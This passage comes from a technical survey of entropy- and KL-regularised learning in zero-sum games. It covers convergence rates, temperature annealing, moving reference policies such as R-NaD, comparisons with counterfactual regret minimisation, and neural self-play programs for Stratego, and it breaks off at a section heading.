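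The table compares these results, ignoring logarithms and all factors other than $\epsilon$.

| Method | States | Game in which the error is measured | Samples for error $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax responses | One | Regularised | $\epsilon^{-1}$ |
| Softmax responses with uniform play | One | Original | $\epsilon^{-8}$ |
| Multiplicative update with entropy | One | Original | $\epsilon^{-8}$ |
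| Stochastic policy extragradient | Many | Original | $\epsilon^{-5.5}$ |
| Softmax responses with uniform play | Many | Original | $\epsilon^{-8}$ |
| Multiplicative update with entropy | Many | Original | Just over $\epsilon^{-9}$ |
| Log barrier | Many | Original | $\epsilon^{-4}$ |

The Markov-game bounds are all too large to use for choosing a sample size. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the discount factor alone multiplies the bound for stochastic policy extragradient by $10^{27}$ and the bound for the log barrier by $10^{18}$.

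### Learning from logged games

Sometimes a learner can't play and has only records of past games. Zhang, Chen and Jiang study this problem for one-step games in which both players see a context, such as a user's question to a language model, and then act. Each record contains the context, both actions and a noisy payoff. Their method fits a payoff function to the records by least squares and solves the resulting game with a KL penalty towards a reference policy. Exploitability in the regularised game falls as $1/n$ with the number of records $n$, whereas earlier analyses gave $1/\sqrt n$. With 100 times as many records, the error bound therefore shrinks by a factor of 100 instead of 10.

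The faster rate comes from the quadratic loss described above, but in a game the two players' errors could reinforce each other. A version of the cancellation argument for the implicit update rules this out. Let $(\mu_\tau,\nu_\tau)$ be the equilibrium for the true payoff table $A$ and $(\hat\mu,\hat\nu)$ the equilibrium for the estimated table $\hat A$. Let $x$ be the sum of the absolute differences between $\hat\mu$ and $\mu_\tau$, and $y$ the same for $\hat\nu$ and $\nu_\tau$. Subtracting the maximiser's two logit equations gives

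$$\tau\log\hat\mu - \tau\log\mu_\tau = \hat A(\hat\nu-\nu_\tau) + (\hat A - A)\nu_\tau + \text{constant}.$$

Multiply by $\hat\mu-\mu_\tau$, sum over actions, do the same for the minimiser and add the results. The terms with $\hat A$ cancel. The left side is at least $\tau(x^2+y^2)$, by Pinsker's inequality, which bounds KL divergence from below by squared distance. The right side is at most $\delta(x+y)$, where $\delta$ is the largest error in any action's payoff against the other player's true equilibrium policy. It follows that

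$$x + y \le \frac{2\delta}{\tau}.$$

The policy errors are therefore proportional to the payoff errors, and the loss is proportional to the square of the payoff errors. With least squares, the squared payoff error shrinks as $1/n$, so the loss does too.

In this argument, payoff errors matter only against an opponent who plays the equilibrium, so the records must cover every deviation by one player against the other's equilibrium policy, but not the cases where both deviate. This condition is called unilateral coverage. Suppose the goalkeeper in the penalty game could also stay in the centre, but no recorded keeper ever did. We then couldn't tell from any number of records whether the striker's policy is exploitable. If the reference policy also gives zero probability to staying in the centre, the regularised exploitability excludes that option, so it can be zero even for a striker whom a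 real keeper could exploit by staying there.

The $1/n$ rate does not hold for the original game. At low temperatures, the argument above bounds the regularised loss by a multiple of $1/(\tau^3 n)$. Approximating a Nash equilibrium to within $\epsilon$ requires $\tau$ of order $\epsilon$, and so on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ records, while methods without regularisation need only $\epsilon^{-2}$. The fast rate is useful when the regularised equilibrium is the goal, for example when developers want a language model to stay close to its reference policy.

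Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, claim the same $1/n$ rate for games with $H$ steps. Their theorem does not establish it. It assumes a condition that rearranges to

$$\frac{1}{\tau} + \log\frac{1}{\alpha} \le \frac{1}{4H^2},$$

where $\alpha$ is now the smallest positive probability in the reference policies. The right side is at most 0.25. If a reference policy uses two or more actions in any state, $\alpha$ is at most ½ and the logarithm is at least 0.69. The condition can therefore hold only if the reference policies are deterministic everywhere, in which case the KL penalty forces the players to copy them and there is nothing to learn. The rate may still be achievable with a different proof.

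Claire Chen and colleagues also argue that the KL penalty replaces pessimism, the usual practice of lowering the estimated payoffs of actions that rarely appear in the data. An action that the reference policy almost never uses stays rare even if the learner overestimates its payoff. But this helps only if the reference policy avoids the actions missing from the data. Shannon entropy favours all actions equally, whether or not they appear in the data.

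### Random actions and distant states

All the Markov-game results in the table assume that play keeps returning to every state. Cai et al. and Zhang require a bound on the expected time to get from any state to any other under every pair of policies, and the other two methods make similar assumptions. Even the penalty game, restarted with a new kick whenever play ends, violates this condition. If the striker always shoots right and the keeper always dives left, every shot goes in and play never reaches the rebound.

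Entropy does not remove the need for such an assumption. For example, a player might start in a 20-step corridor with a reward at the far end, where moving right advances it one step and moving left sends it back to the start. Until the player finds the reward, both actions look equally good, so its logit policy chooses each with probability 1/2 at every temperature. The player then needs about 2.1 million moves on average to reach the end, and each extra step in the corridor doubles that number. The entropy bonus for acting randomly in a state is the same on the thousandth visit as on the first, so it gives the player no reason to seek out new states.

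For games without the coverage assumption, Cai and colleagues keep the entropy term and add a bonus to each player's value estimates that is largest for rarely visited states. This optimism gives players a reason to explore unfamiliar parts of the game until they have enough data about them.

The resulting guarantee, which Cai and colleagues call path convergence, is weaker than last-iterate convergence. In the states that play visits, the average exploitability of the current policies falls as $t^{-1/10}$, assuming that both players continue optimally afterwards. Policies in unvisited states may remain poor, and an opponent who changes strategy could steer play into those states.

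The method adds an entropy term to Nash V-learning, which already used optimism bonuses. Nash V-learning can find an approximate equilibrium by averaging its policies, but the policies it plays during training are not guaranteed to converge. In the combined method, the bonus handles exploration and the entropy term stabilises the policies. When Cai and colleagues wrote, it was an open problem whether independent learners could have last-iterate convergence without a coverage assumption. Zhang's faster method still relies on that assumption.

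## Setting the temperature and removing the bias it causes

Lowering the temperature $\tau$ brings the policies that players converge to closer to a Nash equilibrium, but slows convergence. In the lopsided two-by-two game, lowering $\tau$ from 1 to 0.01 cut the exploitability of the QRE from 0.195 to 0.003. For payoffs between −1 and 1, the same change raised the worst-case iteration count for magnetic mirror descent from 20 to 138,000. *The Harder Path* (2026) describes the same trade-off for players who see only their own payoffs, with a KL penalty towards arbitrary reference policies.

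A trainer can choose a temperature low enough for the required accuracy, lower the temperature during training, or keep the temperature fixed and move the reference policy.

### Fixing the temperature from a target error

For any pair of policies, exploitability in the original game is at most exploitability in the regularised game plus $\tau(\log|\mathcal{A}|+\log|\mathcal{B}|)/(1-\gamma)$, by the same steps that bounded the bias of the QRE. A trainer who wants an error of at most $\epsilon$ can allow half of it for the bias and half for incomplete convergence:

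$$\tau = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon}{2(\log|\mathcal{A}|+\log|\mathcal{B}|)}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, ten actions per player, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this gives $\tau \approx 0.00011$. Values in this game can reach 100, but at that temperature an advantage of only 0.001 in action value multiplies an action's odds by 10,000. The nested method's iteration bound grows as $1/(\tau(1-\gamma)^2)$, which is about 92 million here, before constants and logarithms.

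Practitioners use much higher temperatures. In *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks by self-play on versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves. They lowered the temperature over time, reaching 0.05 after ten million steps. In single-agent tests, they used 0.01 for Atari games and 0.0001 for simulated robots. Ma tried six temperatures between 0.5 and 0.001 on random games with five steps.

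The length of the game accounts for a factor of 36 in the gap between 0.05 and 0.00011. Ordinary tic-tac-toe ends within nine moves, so the two players' entropies add up to at most $\log 9! \approx 12.8$, compared with 461 in the discounted example. For the same $\epsilon$, the formula gives $\tau \approx 0.0039$.

The remaining factor of 13 reflects how much bias trainers tolerate. At $\tau = 0.05$, the bound on the bias in tic-tac-toe is 0.64, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. The true bias is probably several times smaller, as it was in the lopsided game. Sampling noise and network errors may also cause more error than the bias does, and a lower temperature makes the policy more sensitive to them. Some of these coefficients are also not in units of reward, because common single-agent training code standardises its payoff estimates before each update. The formula is therefore most useful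 as a lower limit on the temperature, since going below it slows training to gain more accuracy than the trainer specified.

### Gradient steps with a falling temperature

Zeng and colleagues lower the temperature while the players take ordinary gradient steps. Each policy comes from a table of parameters, $\mu(a \mid s) \propto e^{\theta(s,a)}$ and $\nu(b \mid s) \propto e^{\psi(s,b)}$. Let $J_\tau$ be the soft value averaged over starting states. The maximiser moves first, and the minimiser then responds to the maximiser's new policy:

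$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta J_\tau(\theta_k,\psi_k), \qquad \psi_{k+1} = \psi_k - \beta\,\nabla_\psi J_\tau(\theta_{k+1},\psi_k).$$

The objective is not concave in $\theta$, so a small gradient might in principle mean that the player is stuck at a poor policy. A gradient-domination condition rules this out. Let $n$ be the number of states, $w$ the smallest probability of starting in any state, and $\mu_{\min}$ the smallest action probability in the maximiser's policy. Then

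$$\|\nabla_\theta J_\tau\|^2 \ge \frac{2(1-\gamma)\tau w^2}{n}\,\mu_{\min}^2\,\Big(\max_{\mu'}J_\tau(\mu',\nu) - J_\tau(\mu,\nu)\Big).$$

The bracketed term is what the maximiser could still gain against the current opponent. If the gradient is zero, this term is also zero, so the maximiser is already playing a best response. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition in optimisation is a similar inequality with a constant factor, and it lets gradient descent converge linearly without convexity.

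Here the factor is not constant. It contains $\mu_{\min}^2$ because a softmax gradient is proportional to the action's own probability, so a player who has almost stopped playing a good action is slow to return to it. It also contains $\tau$, so the inequality gives no useful bound for the unregularised game.

To keep $\mu_{\min}$ away from zero, Zeng and colleagues assume that there is a constant $c > 0$ such that the QRE gives every action a probability of at least $c$, in every state and at every temperature. They track the error $\Delta_k = 3\delta_k^\mu + \delta_k^\nu$. Here $\delta_k^\mu$ is how far the soft value that the maximiser's policy guarantees falls short of the soft minimax value, and $\delta_k^\nu$ is what the minimiser could gain by best-responding. If the initial error is at most $\tau wc^2/(64\log 2)$ and the steps are small enough,

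$$\Delta_k \le \Big(1 - \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\alpha\tau w^2c^2}{32n}\Big)^k \Delta_0.$$

The initial condition keeps the players close enough to the QRE that their own action probabilities stay above a fraction of $c$. Uniform policies satisfy this condition at a high enough temperature, because the QRE is then almost uniform too.

The theorem also requires the maximiser to learn much more slowly than the minimiser, with $\alpha/\beta$ at most proportional to $\tau^2$. Each update therefore removes a fraction of the error proportional to $\tau^3$. The constants are also tiny. In the two-state game described below, with rewards scaled to between 0 and 1, $c$ is at most about 0.09. At $\tau = 1$, the theorem then permits a maximiser step size of about $2\times 10^{-20}$, and the bound halves every $10^{25}$ updates.

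### Two schedules and what they assume

In the geometric schedule, the players run many updates at a fixed temperature, multiply the temperature by a constant below 1, and continue from their current policies. The constant has to be close to 1, because each reduction moves the QRE and the players must still satisfy the initial condition at the new temperature. With the published constants, halving the temperature in the two-state game takes about 180,000 reductions. The number of updates between reductions grows as $1/\tau^3$, so most of the updates happen at the last temperatures. The total number of updates is of order $\epsilon^{-3}$ for a target error $\epsilon$ in the original game.

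The other schedule lowers the temperature at every update:

$$\tau_k = \frac{\tau_0}{(k+h)^{1/3}}, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{\alpha_0}{(k+h)^{2/3}}, \qquad \beta_k = \beta_0,$$

where $h$ is a constant offset. The exponents follow from the $\tau^3$ rate. Since $\alpha_k$ is proportional to $\tau_k^2$, each update closes a fraction of the error proportional to $1/k$. The temperature falls by a fraction of about $1/(3k)$ per update, so with suitable constants the players keep up with the moving QRE. If the temperature fell as a faster power of $k$, they would drop behind. The error in the original game falls as $k^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many updates.

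Two of the inequalities that Zeng and colleagues use to compare temperatures lack a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. For example, if all $|\mathcal{A}|$ of the maximiser's actions give zero reward and the opponent has only one action, the soft value is $\tau\log|\mathcal{A}|/(1-\gamma)$, which exceeds the paper's bound of $\tau\log|\mathcal{A}|$. Restoring the factor should change the constants but not the rates.

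The assumption about $c$ is more restrictive. As $\tau$ falls, the QRE probability of any action that no Nash equilibrium uses goes to zero, so the theorems exclude every game that has such an action in some state. Zeng and colleagues call the assumption an artefact of their proof. Even when it holds, the guaranteed rate is proportional to $c^4$, because $c^2$ also limits the maximiser's step size. The guarantee is therefore weakest in games where good play uses some action only rarely.

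### The two-state simulations

The test game has two states, two actions per player, $\gamma = 0.9$ and the rewards

$$r(1) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad r(2) = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 4 \\ 3 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Zeng and colleagues ran 50,000 iterations with $\tau_k = (k+1)^{-1/3}$ and constant step sizes of 0.001 and 0.01, which differ from those in their theorem. The last iterate oscillated at first and converged smoothly after about 10,000 iterations. Without regularisation, it did not converge. The average of the unregularised policies converged, but more slowly than the regularised last iterate.

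The paper measures convergence in values, which hides a sizeable bias in the policies. In the exact Nash equilibrium, both players choose their first action in state 1 with probability 0.850. The paper lists 0.812 for the maximiser and 0.880 for the minimiser as an approximate equilibrium, but these are the QRE probabilities at $\tau = 0.01$. When the run ended, $\tau$ had fallen only to 0.027, where the QRE probabilities are 0.73 and 0.91. The action values in this state differ by less than 0.44, so even a low temperature shifts the policies noticeably. For the same reason, the shift has little effect on the value. When the listed policies play each other, the average value is within 0.01 of the true value of about 40.

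Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the assumption about $c$ matters by trying a game with a deterministic equilibrium. The method converged, but the test was easy because each player has one action that is better whatever the opponent does. Plain gradient steps converged as well. A game whose equilibrium mixes some actions and leaves out others would have been more informative.

### Annealing magnetic mirror descent

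Lowering the temperature alone doesn't work for magnetic mirror descent, whose guarantee requires a step size $\eta$ of at most $\tau/L^2$. In matching pennies with $\eta = 0.1$, play starts to spiral outwards again once $\tau$ drops below about 0.05. If the step size shrinks in proportion to the temperature, each iteration removes a fraction of the error proportional to $\tau^2$. By the reasoning that gave the exponent 1/3, the temperature can then fall about as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$, though this argument is a heuristic and doesn't prove convergence. Sokota and colleagues used schedules of this form in most of their annealing experiments, for example $\eta_t = \tau_t = 1/\sqrt{t}$ in Kuhn poker.

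Sampled play makes annealing harder because importance-weighted payoffs become noisier as actions become rarer. Sokota and colleagues set the temperature 25 to 100 times higher when they replaced exact payoffs with samples in four small card, dice and board games. In Leduc poker they used a temperature of $300/\sqrt{t}$, which is still 0.3 after a million iterations. *NashPG* (2025) reports that annealing with sampled gradients was slow and diverged late in training, even when the step size also fell to zero.

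Perolat and colleagues found something similar with neural networks in Leduc poker, where they lowered the temperature exponentially from 1 to various final values. A final value of 0.05 gave their lowest exploitability, 0.10, compared with 0.12 for Neural Fictitious Self-Play, but the algorithm could diverge when the final value was low. A good schedule can still work at scale. According to *EMAgnet* (2026), researchers reached superhuman play in the board game Stratego partly by lowering the regularisation coefficients as a power of training time.

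### Keeping the temperature and moving the reference

Reference policies that already form a Nash equilibrium cause no bias, but nobody has them at the start. Perolat and colleagues approach them by repeatedly solving the regularised game and making its solution the new reference.

In a matrix game, let $\mu_k$ and $\nu_k$ be the solution of round $k$, starting from uniform policies in round 0. The logit equation with reference $\mu_{k-1}$ is

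$$\mu_k(a) \propto \mu_{k-1}(a)\,e^{[A\nu_k]_a/\tau}.$$

This is the implicit update from earlier, without entropy and with step size $1/\tau$.

To see why the rounds approach equilibrium, let $(\mu^\star,\nu^\star)$ be any Nash equilibrium and write $\zeta$ for a pair of policies, as before. Take logarithms of the update, multiply by $\mu^\star-\mu_k$ and sum over actions. Then do the same for the minimiser and add the results:

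$$\mathrm{KL}(\zeta^\star \| \zeta_k) = \mathrm{KL}(\zeta^\star \| \zeta_{k-1}) - \mathrm{KL}(\zeta_k \| \zeta_{k-1}) - \frac{1}{\tau}\big(\mu^{\star\top}A\nu_k - \mu_k^\top A\nu^\star\big).$$

The last bracket can't be negative, because an equilibrium maximiser earns at least the value of the game against $\nu_k$, and an equilibrium minimiser concedes at most that value to $\mu_k$. So every round reduces the KL divergence between the current policies and every Nash equilibrium by at least the KL divergence between the new policies and the old ones. Since the initial divergence is finite, the changes between rounds must shrink to zero. If a round doesn't change the policies, and they use every action, then all of a player's actions must earn the same against the opponent, so the policies are a Nash equilibrium.

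In the lopsided game, where both players choose their first action with probability 0.4 at equilibrium, the rounds at $\tau = 1$ go as follows:

| Round | Maximiser | Minimiser | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.195 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.354 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 0.379 | 0.391 | 0.083 |
| 6 | 0.398 | 0.409 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.404 | 0.400 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.004 |

With a uniform reference, reaching 0.004 would require a temperature of about 0.012. The temperature now affects only how fast play converges, not where it ends up. Near this equilibrium, each round multiplies the distance to it by 0.64 at $\tau = 1$ and by 0.993 at $\tau = 10$. A low temperature needs fewer rounds, but each round takes longer to solve.

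### Regularised Nash dynamics

Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), the method behind the Stratego program DeepNash, turns this procedure into a learning algorithm by changing the reward:

$$r(s,a,b) - \tau\log\frac{\mu(a \mid s)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + \tau\log\frac{\nu(b \mid s)}{\nu_{\text{ref}}(b \mid s)}.$$

In each round, the players train on this reward with fixed references, then copy their current policies into the references. In continuous time, the players approach each round's solution exponentially fast. In sequential games, though, the guaranteed rate also depends on the smallest probability with which the opponent's play leads to any given decision point, so learning can be slow in positions that the opponent avoids.

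Dividing the penalty by that probability removes the factor from the rate, but the penalties become very large in rare positions, which makes them hard to estimate from samples. Perolat and colleagues' theorem for the moving reference uses the divided penalty and assumes that the players solve every round exactly and that all Nash equilibria use every action. They conjecture that convergence holds without the last condition. *NashDreamer* describes R-NaD as provably convergent, but this applies to an idealised version of the algorithm.

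In their experiments, Perolat and colleagues changed the reference after a fixed number of steps, 40,000 in Kuhn poker and 75,000 in Leduc. In Leduc they spent the first half of each period blending the old reward into the new one to spare the players a sudden change. The method worked even at very high temperatures, so the choice of temperature matters less than it does with annealing.

### Tests against counterfactual regret minimisation

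Sokota and colleagues move the reference at every iteration instead of in rounds. After each update, the new reference is

$$\rho_{t+1}(a) \propto \rho_t(a)^{0.95}\,\mu_{t+1}(a)^{0.05},$$

so it trails behind the learner. In matching pennies with their settings, $\tau = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a linear approximation predicts that the distance from equilibrium halves every 47 iterations. If both the temperature and the step size fall as $1/\sqrt{t}$ instead, the distance also falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$, and each halving takes four times as many iterations in total.

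The experiments compared both versions with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a standard method for solving poker games. At every decision point, CFR tracks each action's regret, which is how much better that action would have done than the current policy, and plays actions with positive regret in proportion to their regret. Its average policy approaches a Nash equilibrium. The experiments used tabular policies and exact payoffs in Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Liar's Dice and a small version of Hex with hidden moves.

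CFR+, an improved variant of CFR, did best overall. Both versions of magnetic mirror descent performed about as well as plain CFR or better, using the last iterate. The moving reference appeared to converge much faster than annealing. It used the same settings in all four games, whereas Sokota and colleagues chose the annealing schedule separately for each game. In Leduc, magnetic mirror descent reached an exploitability of about 0.08 in fewer than 1,000 iterations, compared with 200,000 for the method of Perolat and colleagues.

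The comparison was less favourable to annealed magnetic mirror descent in other settings. On matrix games from Diplomacy, CFR was usually ahead early, and annealed magnetic mirror descent tended to catch up later. With sampled payoffs and no variance reduction, a sampling version of CFR generally did better. According to *EMAgnet*, Sokota and colleagues demonstrated the moving reference only with tables, so these results don't show how well it works with neural networks.

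### Which schedules have proofs

According to *NashDreamer*, neither version that did well in these tests had a known convergence proof as of September 2026. Existing proofs cover related methods. For annealing, the theorems of Zeng and colleagues apply to gradient steps with exact gradients and fully mixed equilibria, and Cai and colleagues proved slower rates for multiplicative updates with sampled payoffs.

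*Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games* (2023) comes closest for a moving reference. Its players run mirror descent with a pull towards a reference, which they replace with their current policies after a fixed number of iterations. The paper proves a last-iterate convergence rate in monotone games, a class that includes all two-player zero-sum matrix games. Unlike the theorem of Perolat and colleagues, the proof allows for the error left when the players stop each round before it converges. With exact payoffs, the step size can stay constant if it is below $2\tau/(3\tau^2+8L^2)$, which is about 0.18 when $\tau = L = 1$.

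If a game has several Nash equilibria, the choice of procedure can also affect which one the players reach. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (2026) describes magnetic mirror descent with a moving reference as the algorithmic analogue of following the QRE from infinite temperature down to zero. The analogy is loose when the temperature stays fixed. Consider the payoff table

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

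The maximiser should always play the first row, and any policy is then optimal for the minimiser. Annealing with a uniform reference leads the minimiser to play each column half the time, which is the equilibrium with the most entropy. Repeated rounds at $\tau = 1$ lead it to play the second column 70% of the time, because that column did better in the early rounds, when the maximiser still sometimes played the second row. Both outcomes are exact equilibria, but the second gives the maximiser a lower payoff if it plays the second row by mistake.

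### When the bias is useful

Sometimes the QRE is itself the goal, since a trainer may want a model of players who make mistakes, or an opponent that a person can beat, as in the work of Grau-Moya and colleagues. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) note in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* that the QRE often fits human behaviour better than a Nash equilibrium does. The reference policy can also carry information about people. Sokota and colleagues mention piKL, a planning method that aims to predict human moves better by penalising KL divergence from a policy learnt by imitation.

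In these cases, the temperature describes the players, so it makes sense to estimate it from their behaviour. Taking logarithms of the maximiser's logit equation and comparing action $a$ with action 1 gives

$$[A\nu_\tau]_a - [A\nu_\tau]_1 = \tau\log\frac{\mu_\tau(a)}{\mu_\tau(1)}.$$

If the payoffs are known, $\tau$ is therefore the difference in expected payoff between two actions divided by their log-odds. Suppose the maximiser in the lopsided game plays its first action 48.9% of the time and the minimiser plays its first action 39.1% of the time. The minimiser's expected loss is then 0.443 higher in the first column than in the second, and its log-odds of playing the first column are −0.443, so $\tau \approx 1$. With 1,000 observed rounds, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.23. The maximiser's choices give almost no information about $\tau$, because its two actions have nearly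 the same expected payoff and it plays them nearly equally often.

If the payoffs and the temperature are both unknown, only the ratio of payoffs to temperature can be recovered from observed play, so a careful player with small payoffs can behave exactly like a careless player with large ones.

Virk and colleagues resolve this by fixing the scale of the payoffs in advance. They assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of known features and that the weight vector has length 1. Their method estimates the action probabilities from observed frequencies and uses them to set up one linear equation like the one above for each action after a player's first. Solving these equations by least squares gives the weights divided by $\tau$. Since the weight vector has length 1, this solution has length $1/\tau$.

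The features are necessary because two players with ten actions each provide only 18 equations for 100 payoffs. The equations must also determine the weights uniquely, and the observed play must not be uniform, so $\tau$ cannot be estimated from equilibrium play in matching pennies. Under these conditions, the errors in $\tau$ and in the weights shrink as $N^{-1/2}$, where $N$ is the number of observed rounds. The guarantee also requires a minimum probability for every action, since the logarithm of a rare action's frequency is hard to estimate. If the assumed length of the weight vector is wrong by some factor, the estimate of $\tau$ is wrong by the same factor, but the relative sizes of the weights stay correct.

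Virk and colleagues extend the method to Markov games, where the payoffs in the logit equations are soft action values, which include future rewards. In their simulations, the errors shrank at about the same rate when the method also estimated the transition probabilities. Real players may not follow the logit model. When the payoffs are known, a simple check is to estimate $\tau$ separately from each player's behaviour. If the estimates differ by more than sampling error, the players either have different temperatures or are not playing a logit equilibrium.

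## Training neural-network agents by self-play

The convergence theorems so far concern policies stored as tables, with a separate entry for every action in every state. Large games have too many states for this. In Stratego, for example, each player starts by arranging 40 pieces whose identities are hidden from the opponent, and there are more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements. Programs for such games instead use a neural network, with one set of weights $\theta$ that determines the policy in every state.

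### What changes with a network

With a table, a learner can update one state without changing the others. A gradient step on a network changes weights that all states share, so learning to attack in one state can alter play in thousands of others. The learner also estimates the gradient from a batch of sampled games, which makes it noisy. The guarantee that each update brings the policies closer to the QRE by a fixed fraction therefore doesn't hold for any particular state.

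Hidden information adds a difficulty that the Markov games of earlier sections lack. Suppose a poker player holds a strong or a weak card with equal probability and can bet 1 into a pot of 1. An opponent who calls wins 2 against the weak card and loses 1 against the strong one, so calling breaks even when one bet in three is a bluff. To keep that ratio, the player should bet the weak card half the time if it always bets the strong card, but only a quarter of the time if it bets the strong card half the time. The right policy for one card depends on the policy for a card the player doesn't hold, so a program can't simply solve one position at a time, working backwards from the end.

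Magnetic mirror descent on single moves has only experimental support in games of this kind, even in tabular form with exact payoffs. The evidence for neural-network versions is also experimental, and much of it comes from programs that combine entropy regularisation with many other techniques.

### The PPO loss, term by term

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a standard policy-gradient method for single agents. In self-play, one network usually plays both sides. It collects a batch of games with its current weights, and then takes several gradient steps on that batch. Let $h$ be what the acting player has observed so far, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the policy that collected the data, and $w = \pi_\theta(a \mid h)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid h)$ the factor by which the new policy has changed the probability of the action taken. The advantage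 $\hat A$ estimates how much better that action was than the policy's average in that position. With an entropy bonus and a penalty on leaving the current policy, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\min\big(w\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(w,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat A\big) - \tau\,\mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta) + \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}})\Big],$$

plus a term that trains the network's value estimates.

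Each term of the loss corresponds to a term of magnetic mirror descent. Without clipping, the average of $w\hat A$ over actions drawn from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is $\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\hat A(a)$. This equals the new policy's expected payoff minus a constant, which is the first term of magnetic mirror descent. The entropy bonus equals a KL penalty towards the uniform policy, up to a constant, so it corresponds to the magnet. The last term penalises distance from the current policy, with $\eta$ as the step size. A learner that had exact advantages and minimised the unclipped loss separately in every position would be running magnetic mirror descent.

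Clipping also limits the size of the update, and it can take effect long before the KL penalty does. In a position with two equally likely actions whose advantages are 0.1 and −0.1, magnetic mirror descent with $\tau = 1/\eta = 0.05$ raises the probability of the better action from 0.5 to 0.88 in one update, and to 0.95 after a second update with the same advantages. With clipping at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the payoff term stops increasing once the probability reaches 0.6.

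Some programs leave out the KL penalty. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, use only clipping and an entropy bonus. They note that adding the KL term would recover magnetic mirror descent, but training was stable without it, and omitting it saves one pass through the old network for each minibatch.

### Entropy in the loss and entropy in the reward

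The entropy bonus in this loss covers only the current position, and the equilibrium under this convention is the agent QRE. Including entropy in the reward also changes the advantages, because the value of each action then includes the entropy of later play.

In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) use both forms in their Stratego program, Ataraxos. One network arranges the pieces and another moves them. The setup network fills 40 squares one at a time, choosing among up to 12 types of piece. An entropy bonus on each choice alone would favour all available types equally, so at a very high temperature the first square would hold the flag with probability 1/12. In a uniformly random setup that probability is 1/40, because each player has only one flag to place on the 40 squares. To favour random setups, the bonus for each choice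 must also include the entropy of the choices for the squares still to be filled.

The setup network therefore uses the advantage

$$\hat A = \big(o - v(\sigma)\big) + \tau\big(-\log\pi(\bar\sigma \mid \sigma) - \hat H(\sigma)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the partial setup, $\bar\sigma$ the finished one and $o$ the result of the game, from −1 to 1. The first bracket compares the result with the network's prediction $v(\sigma)$. The second compares how improbable the rest of the setup was with the network's prediction $\hat H(\sigma)$ of the remaining entropy. Learning that second prediction is the extra cost of putting entropy in the reward. Subtracting the opponent's setup entropy as well would make no difference, since neither player's placements can affect the other's.

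For the moves, Ataraxos keeps the penalty in the loss but replaces the uniform policy with another magnet, which picks a movable piece at random and then one of that piece's legal moves at random. A uniform policy over all moves would favour scouts, which have more legal moves because they can cross the board in a straight line while other pieces move one square.

### The 2022 tests and DeepNash

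The first tests of magnetic mirror descent with neural networks used Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 3 × 3 Dark Hex, two small games in which players don't see where their opponent has played. Sokota and colleagues took the PPO implementation from the software library RLlib, reversed the direction of its KL penalty, and made the temperature and step size decrease during training. They compared the result with RLlib's PPO at its default settings and with Neural Fictitious Self-Play, the averaging method described earlier.

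The games were too large for exploitability to be computed exactly, so a separate opponent was trained against each finished policy for ten million steps. The table shows each opponent's average result, where 1 means it won every game and 0 means it broke even.

| Method | Dark Hex, 1 million steps | Dark Hex, 10 million | Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, 1 million | Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
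| PPO, default settings | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Neural Fictitious Self-Play | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Magnetic mirror descent | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.15 |

A player who moved at random had exploitability scores of 0.74 and 0.78, so default PPO was easier to exploit after ten million training steps than random play. Yet the same PPO agents beat a simple bot in Dark Hex by a larger margin than any other learner did.

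These results don't show what the entropy term contributed. Magnetic mirror descent also had a different KL penalty and annealed coefficients, and it was the only method that Sokota and colleagues tuned. The tuning also favoured it in the comparison with Neural Fictitious Self-Play, but Neural Fictitious Self-Play was given the legal moves, which the other two methods had to learn from penalties.

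In the same year, DeepNash applied regularised Nash dynamics, with its moving reference policy, to the full game of Stratego. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash as the first program to reach human-expert level in a complex board game without search. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), DeepNash ranked third among players on the Gravon website.

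DeepNash also uses neural replicator dynamics, which drops the factor that makes an ordinary softmax policy gradient slow to raise the probability of rare actions. DeepNash's success shows that a regularised learner can work at this scale, but not how much regularisation contributed.

DeepNash's level of play is also in dispute. Sokota and colleagues, whose own program competes with it, point out that most strong players had left the Gravon site by 2022 and that its final ranking for the year lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know that they were facing a fixed strategy, which they could have probed for weaknesses. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it.

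### Seven thousand runs with exact exploitability

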